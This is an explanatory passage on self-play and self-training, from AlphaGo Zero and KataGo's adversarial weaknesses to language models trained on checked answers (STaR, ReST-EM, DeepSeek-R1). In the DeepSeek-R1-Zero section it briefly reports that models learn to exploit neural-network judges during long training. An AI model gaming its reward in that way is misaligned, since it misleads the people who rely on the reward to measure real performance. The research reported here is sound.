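The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned which groups of stones can survive and how stones influence distant parts of the board. It found standard human corner sequences, used some of them for a while, and later favored variations that professionals had not known. Surprisingly, it learned ladders, which are chases that can run diagonally across the whole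 board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

A second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers, and the program played 29 million games over 40 days. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. The table gives Elo ratings from a separate tournament with five seconds per move.

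| Player | Started from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Random play | 3,055 |

The difference between two ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$ gives the chance that player $a$ wins:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

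With a lead of 327 rating points, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master, close to the 89% it won at a slower pace. A clean sweep is harder to convert into a rating gap. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game would still win 100 in a row about one time in 20, so the 100–0 score alone shows only that the gap is at least about 600 points, with 95% confidence. Estimates of larger gaps depend on chains of results among players of intermediate strength.

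*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900. Taken literally, the rating gap means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. This is only a rough guide, since the human and program ratings come from different sets of games. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. Researchers later trained opponents to find weaknesses in strong Go programs, and those opponents beat the programs.

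The last row of the table shows how much the search contributes. Without it, the network plays its most probable move and its rating falls by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was still slightly above Fan Hui's rating at the time of his match with AlphaGo, 2,908. The imitation network in the 2016 program was rated only 1,517 without search, though it was also much smaller. Training had therefore stored in the network's weights much of what the searches found, but most of AlphaGo Zero's lead over people still came from computation during the game.

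### Human games compared with self-play

In the DeepMind post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the program is strong because it is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. The experiments show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human games, but not that human games would have held it back.

The 100–0 match is weak evidence on this point because the two programs also had different kinds of network. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by training four networks on the same self-play games. Switching to a design with shortcuts between layers, as in AlphaGo Zero, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value networks added about another 600. Together these gains are nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, although they may not be exactly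 the same in other settings.

A fairer comparison used a network with the same design as in the three-day run but trained it to imitate human moves from the Go server KGS. This network predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Self-play trained the program to win, and predicting professional moves more accurately did not make the other network the stronger player.

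It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did, but their table lists a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-taught network. If the table is right, the self-taught network judged positions better even in games between people.

Even with the same network design, several things differed at once:

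- Human data gave the network one move to copy in each position, while the search gave it a probability for every move, which carries more information.
- The human games came from an online server with mostly amateur players, so the experiment did not test imitation of the best professionals.
- Training on human games gave the value term only 1% of its usual weight, to avoid memorising results. Self-play training gave both terms equal weight.
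- The self-taught program kept producing new games at its current level, and it produced millions of them. The human collection was fixed.

The human-trained network also got no self-play training after it learned to imitate human moves. Testing whether a human start helps or hurts would require training a network on human games and then continuing with exactly the same self-play as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master comes closest. It had a human start and used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it also kept the handmade input features and fast simulated games from AlphaGo Lee. Its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero could be due to the human start, the features, the simulated games, or a difference in the amount of training.

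Silver and colleagues did not test self-play without search in the AlphaGo Zero setup. The policy network of the 2016 AlphaGo, however, trained by self-play without search for a day. It then won just over 80% of games against the network it started from, a gain of roughly 240 Elo points, which is small next to AlphaGo Zero's gains. The two programs differed in network, starting point and length of training, but the result is consistent with search accounting for much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement.

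Training used no human games, but the programmers supplied the exact rules, a scoring method and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. They also chose a network suited to grids and tuned the search settings using an earlier run. Training then ran without intervention.

### Chess, shogi and learned rules

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the method depended on anything special about Go. Its system, AlphaZero, used the same algorithm and network design for all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The researchers dropped rotations and reflections, which would not work in chess, and allowed for draws. They also dropped the 55% test and always used the latest network to generate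 games. They trained a separate network for each game and still built in the rules.

| Game | Opponent | Training time | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 13 days | Won 61% of games |

The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo already played better than people. They searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them with rules that experts had refined by hand. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth as much thinking time.

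Training times were short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. The chess result is also closer than it looks from the wins and losses alone. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Strong chess players draw most of their games, so a similar difference in skill tends to produce a smaller rating gap in chess than in Go.

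The published AlphaGo Zero results came from single runs, so they did not show whether repeated training would reach similar strength. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and got similar strength each time. AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, but these games share the features that self-play relies on in Go, so its results there are weak evidence about tasks that lack those features.

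MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out which position follows from each move. MuZero's model predicts what the search uses, such as future rewards and promising moves. MuZero matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero in the three board games and set a new record on a standard collection of Atari video games. It could plan without a built-in simulator, but it still had to learn from real games, in an environment that gave correct results.

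### What people have learned from the programs

A program could beat people only by calculating faster, so one way to check whether it has also found new ideas they can use is to look at its effect on human players. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). This seems too harsh, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human sequences without seeing them, and AlphaZero likewise came to play common human chess openings.

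In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's preferred move. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two in percentage points. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

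The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games. After 2016, these novel moves began to appear sooner in the game, and their quality improved. Before the programs arrived, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

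There is good evidence that players learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves. To test whether players had only memorised moves, Shin and colleagues removed all the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and still found a similar rise in quality. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has recorded before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. One weakness of this evidence is that KataGo, which was itself trained by self-play, judged the quality of every move, so players who adopted its style would tend to score well.

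*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. Another study covered there found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

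Chess offers a more direct test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They started with lines of play that the program's search had chosen and compared them with worse lines it had rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity inside one layer of the network $t$ moves into a chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same point in a rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector $v$ with as few non-zero entries as possible for which

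$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step. Such a vector represents something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one, and they call it a concept.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept vector only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This selection removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the vector to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. In one surviving example, a bishop move provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance looks harmless but weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later.

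The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The study had four participants and no control group, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider such priming possible but less likely in players who already routinely search for unusual ideas. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute all of AlphaZero's advantage to speed, since the players used some of its ideas without its computing power.

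Go professionals now train with such programs every day. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, they often reproduce the recommended moves instead of developing their own style, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of copying, because Shin and colleagues found about 40% agreement in the early part of games from a period mostly before AlphaGo, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

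Human players have kept some of their old opening habits since the programs arrived. Beheim analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest disruption in the first two moves. Opening choices shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared on the scale of the 1930s experiments. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, who looked at the first 60 moves, because players mostly kept the same general openings and changed how they continued from them.

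## Games and opponents that defeat self-taught players

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play unusually well because two players with opposite interests take turns and both can see the whole board. Self-play has also produced superhuman programs in games that lack some of these features, but researchers usually had to change the method first. Even in Go, researchers have trained opponents that regularly beat a superhuman program but play so badly that amateurs can beat them.

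### How self-play can go in circles

A rock-paper-scissors program that learns only to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, so a test against the previous version would show steady progress even though the program was not improving overall.

One remedy, which game theorists call fictitious play, is to train against all past versions instead of only the latest. After one round of rock and one of paper, the best reply to the mix is paper again, because it beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors first becomes a best reply once the history contains more paper than rock. After nine rounds the history might contain four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and with more rounds the shares approach one third each. In two-player zero-sum games the average of all the versions converges to an equilibrium,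 although the latest version may keep cycling.

A player's exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could win against it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\sigma$ against the player $\pi$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value $v$ is the result when both sides play as well as possible, which is 0 in a balanced game. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every game. The mix after nine rounds has an exploitability of 1/9, and an equal mix of the three moves has 0. Average strength, unlike exploitability, depends on which opponents a player faces, so the rock player would finish first in a tournament full of scissors players.

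### Training against a population

Most games mix cycles with ordinary differences in skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares these games to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that skill. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, roughly because there are few ways to play perfectly or terribly and many ways to be mediocre.

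"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures the width by first calculating an equilibrium among a collection of strategies. The strategies that the equilibrium uses form the first cluster. The paper then removes that cluster and repeats the calculation with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors would all be in one cluster, while three players of clearly different skill would each get their own. The spinning-top shape appeared in the nine games the paper tested.

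This shape helps explain why a learner may need several opponents at once. In a game where the more skilled player always wins and equally skilled players are separated by rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces only a beginner who plays rock can win by becoming a beginner who plays paper. To beat beginners of all three styles, it has to become more skilled. The wider the top is at the learner's level, the more opponents it needs.

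DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, is the best-known program trained against a population of opponents. Its training league kept past versions of the main players as opponents and added specialised players, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the others. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main players had to train against that exploiter and fix the weakness. AlphaStar's players first learned from human games, so its success doesn't show that training against a population is enough without human data.

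Human games also fit the spinning-top picture. According to *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), cycles are strong among players rated 1300 to 1700, which may be one reason people get stuck at that level. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycles at middle ratings. If the pattern also holds for programs, cycles should matter less as self-play makes programs stronger, but the Go experiments below are evidence against this.

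### Stratego and hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until that piece fights, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

A strong move in Go stays strong even if the opponent expects it. In Stratego, a player who always hides the flag in the same corner will soon lose it, so good players have to bluff and vary their play. Whether a bluff is worth trying depends on how often the opponent falls for it, which changes during self-play training. This can produce the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

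DeepMind (2022) noted that AlphaZero's methods don't transfer easily to Stratego, and that poker methods don't either because a Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves. DeepMind's program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

A later program, Ataraxos, was clearly superhuman. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it entirely by self-play. They dampened the cycles by limiting each change to the policy in two ways. In its simplest form, the update is

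$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right]$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The term with $\alpha$ pulls the policy toward a fixed reference $\rho$, which for Ataraxos's moves picks a piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

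Rock-paper-scissors shows why both limits matter. Let $\rho$ be equal thirds, and suppose the policy is already close to that. Each update in self-play then multiplies the remaining distance by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

Without the pull ($\alpha = 0$), this is always greater than 1, so the policy spirals outward. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0.985, and every update brings the policy 1.5% closer to equilibrium. With the same pull but a step size of 1, it is 1.05 and the policy spirals outward. The steps therefore have to be small relative to the pull. But a strong pull keeps the policy too close to random play, so Sokota and colleagues started with a strong pull and large steps and reduced both during training.

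The main training run took a week on 16 chips and produced 163 million finished games. Training cost less than $8,000, including the cost of training a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. The match therefore partly tested how exploitable the program was, as well as its average strength. That test was limited, because a person can try far fewer ideas in 20 games than a program trained to find weaknesses can try in millions.

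One of the team's experiments shows how a program can overfit to itself. Before each move, Ataraxos simulates continuations in which its own network plays both sides, and adjusts its policy toward the moves that did well. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, the rating dropped to 1,733, far below the level without search. The search had found moves that exploited quirks of the network but did not work against other opponents.

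The same approach set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In two-player games, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25. But its partner was another copy of the program, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would play with a human.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

Diplomacy shows more directly how much the choice of partners matters. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map. DORA, an earlier program, learned by self-play without human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, it became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version. In the full game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself, probably because other players did not share the copies' conventions, such as ways to signal support through moves.

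To repair this, researchers used a pull like the one in Ataraxos, but toward human play instead of random play. They first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate people. The program then chooses a policy that gets good results without departing too far from $\tau$. For fixed estimates of the action values $q(a)$, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose people choose one of two moves 98% of the time and the other 2%, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the rare move is better by 0.05, the program plays it only about 3% of the time. If it is better by 0.5, the program plays it about 75% of the time. The program therefore keeps human habits where they cost little and drops them where they cost a lot.

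The Diplomacy paper describes earlier experiments in which this method predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. Those predictions matter because the program has to plan around what the other players will do. However, the method requires human games, so it lacks the independence from human data that made AlphaGo Zero remarkable.

Self-play has not yet clearly produced a better player than people at the full game of Diplomacy, which includes negotiation. Clubic reports that Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online league, and that its creator still described it as human-level.

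### The opponents that beat KataGo

Self-play is guaranteed in theory to produce an unexploitable player in a game like Go, but only in idealised versions of the method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close a real program comes. They used KataGo, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

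Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because that would require finding the best possible opponent in a game with about $10^{172}$ positions. The researchers instead trained an adversary, an opponent meant to beat this one program. KataGo is at least as exploitable as the adversary's win rate shows, but if the adversary failed, KataGo could still have a weakness that it had not found.

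The adversary trained much as AlphaZero does, with three changes:

- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because a new network would lose every game to the final version.

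The first adversary exploited the rules to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the game ends when both players pass, and a few stray stones can deny a player credit for territory that people would count. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

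The researchers repeated the training against the corrected version, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how it did against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
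| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. If the game is balanced, the adversary's 97.3% win rate at that setting means KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of 1. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at 10 million simulations is also imprecise. It comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

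KataGo loses these games because it misjudges groups of stones that form a loop. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary plays so that KataGo's stones join into a large loop around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. Often it drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the loop.

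The weakness extends beyond one particular sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used loops to beat several other strong Go programs. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program.

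The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats all amateurs, and most amateurs beat the adversary. This rock-paper-scissors cycle includes a player far above the middle of the spinning top, so becoming very strong doesn't necessarily eliminate cycles. Cycles may still become rarer among strong players, since the adversary is weak by ordinary standards. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they rank all players on a single scale.

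### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a loop was forming. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this defence over a longer period and tried two others. They tested each defence by training new adversaries against the finished program.

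| Program | Simulations per move | Weakness | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Loop | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger loop | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Loop | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Loop | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | Loop | 78% |

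In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so KataGo loses a large area. Its network had trained under this rule and received the forbidden moves as an input. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, it soon beat each adversary more than 95% of the time and could still beat the earlier ones. But a new adversary won 81% of games against the defended KataGo after training with less than 5% as much computation. When KataGo's search was increased to 4,096 simulations, this adversary won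 only 4% of games. The last adversary from the nine rounds did better against high search, but training it took 26% as much computation as training the defended KataGo.

People find the different loops much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea, which even beginners can pick up from a short explanation.

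The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might judge a large loop by its parts. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 simulations per move, but an adversary still beat it with loops. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

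Convolutional networks are therefore probably not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to explore positions that would expose it. If neither copy can attack a loop, misjudging loops rarely makes either of them lose. This fits the evidence, but the experiments do not distinguish it from a more general weakness of neural networks.

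A natural test would use a population of different opponents, as Tseng and colleagues recommend, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A program that learns to beat every known adversary may still lose to the next one, so its record against those it trained with is poor evidence of robustness.

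### Nim and the limits of learning by playing

Researchers find weaknesses in self-taught Go programs by attacking them, since nobody knows the best move in most positions. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives the best move in every position, so researchers can test a program's moves more directly.

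To analyze a position, a player writes the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of powers of two. If every power of two appears in an even number of heaps, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves every power in an even number of heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the ones appear in five heaps, the twos in two, the fours in two and the eights in one. Removing the heap of 9 leaves four ones and no eights, so it is a winning first move.

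Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its network picked winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps, but was hardly better than random with seven, even though the researchers raised the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 for the seven-heap game.

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, whether a number is odd or even, which neural networks find hard to learn. Seeing part of a Go board usually gives a player some idea of who is ahead, while a Nim player who can see all but one of the heaps knows almost nothing about who is winning. A half-trained network therefore can't form a rough estimate first and refine it later. Self-play makes this worse because the early games are full of mistakes, so positions are often labeled with the wrong winner. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis had found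 that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity.

They also report that the network correctly predicted the winner in 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. These figures are hard to interpret, so the results for moves are better evidence. Exactly 90% of five-heap positions are wins for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90%. With seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right more than 90% of the time on a random sample of positions, so 50% is the right baseline for guessing only if the test had equal numbers of wins and losses.

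Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer the game toward positions it plays well, which may be enough to win every match. Self-taught chess programs also play some positions badly. Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a position from a game against Stockfish, even after searching more than a million positions. A traditional chess program would typically find the checkmate almost at once.

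The seven-heap program was neither a champion nor an expert, but its Elo rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. The program was rated only on games against its own earlier versions, so its rating could rise while the network's choice of moves stayed close to random. The experiments used a small network, and a much larger system might manage more heaps, although adjusting the training settings made little difference.

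## Language models trained on their own checked solutions

When a language model trains on problems with known answers, its answers are checked against a fixed standard, whereas the Nim program played only against its own earlier versions. People supply the problems and an answer key, or a set of tests for a programming task. The model writes the reasoning, and training favours reasoning that ends in a correct answer. This method has produced some of the largest gains in language models' performance in mathematics and programming.

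### STaR

STaR has a language model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the reasoning that reaches the right answer, retrains the model on it and repeats. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and gave it about ten worked examples to start. When the model fails a problem, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the researchers keep it but delete the hint, so the text reads as if the model had solved the problem unaided. Each round of training starts again from the original GPT-J, which helps keep the model from overfitting to the training problems.

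The hints matter most when the model can solve almost none of the problems. In one test, GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits and write out each column with its carry. It got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right from worked examples alone, but 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it made little progress on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% overall, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on answers without working.

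The researchers also tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone | 73.0% | not reported |

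STaR did better than training on answers alone, even though it used fewer problems (only 28.7% of the training set for GSM8K). The model therefore learned something from its own reasoning that it did not learn from the answers. STaR remained well below the human score of 89% on CommonsenseQA. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5% of the problems. The version with hints also trained for ten more rounds.

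STaR needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler form of the loop to PaLM 2, a family of much larger Google models. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many attempts at each problem instead of using hints. They sampled 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

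The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target and fitting a model to it. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the target is

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} r(x,y')\,p(y'\mid x)}$$

Suppose a model writes one correct solution 15% of the time, another 5% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. Filtering removes the wrong solutions but keeps the ratio between the correct ones, so the training target gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%.

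The largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 percentage points on new MATH problems, and a smaller one gained 5.94. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models benefit more. The difference is small, though, and repeating the runs to measure chance variation would have cost too much.

In mathematics, several rounds of training worked better than one large round. The largest model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, while a single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%. In programming, a second round worsened results on new problems, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had about a third as many problems as MATH.

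"Beyond Human Data" also compared training on a model's own solutions with training on human ones. For about 5,000 MATH questions, one copy of the model was trained on one human solution per question and another on one correct solution per question that the model had written. The second copy did better. One possible reason is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own. The larger model had also solved more of the problems, so its solutions gave the smaller model a wider range of problems to learn from.

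### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a large model could learn to reason at length without worked examples to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only learned to predict text. They used reinforcement learning, updating the model in many small steps as it worked, rather than collecting solutions and retraining in rounds. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

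Guo and colleagues prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. A program compared mathematical answers with an answer key and ran code against tests. The researchers did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

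Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. This is far above the average contestant's score, but the comparison does not include the best contestants.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Some of the improvement came from the researchers doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at about update 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

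The reward did not depend on readability, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. Its earlier training text was mostly in those two languages. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek-R1 also started with several thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It then went through reinforcement learning, further training on about 800,000 examples (according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), and a final stage that included rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table shows some of the results.

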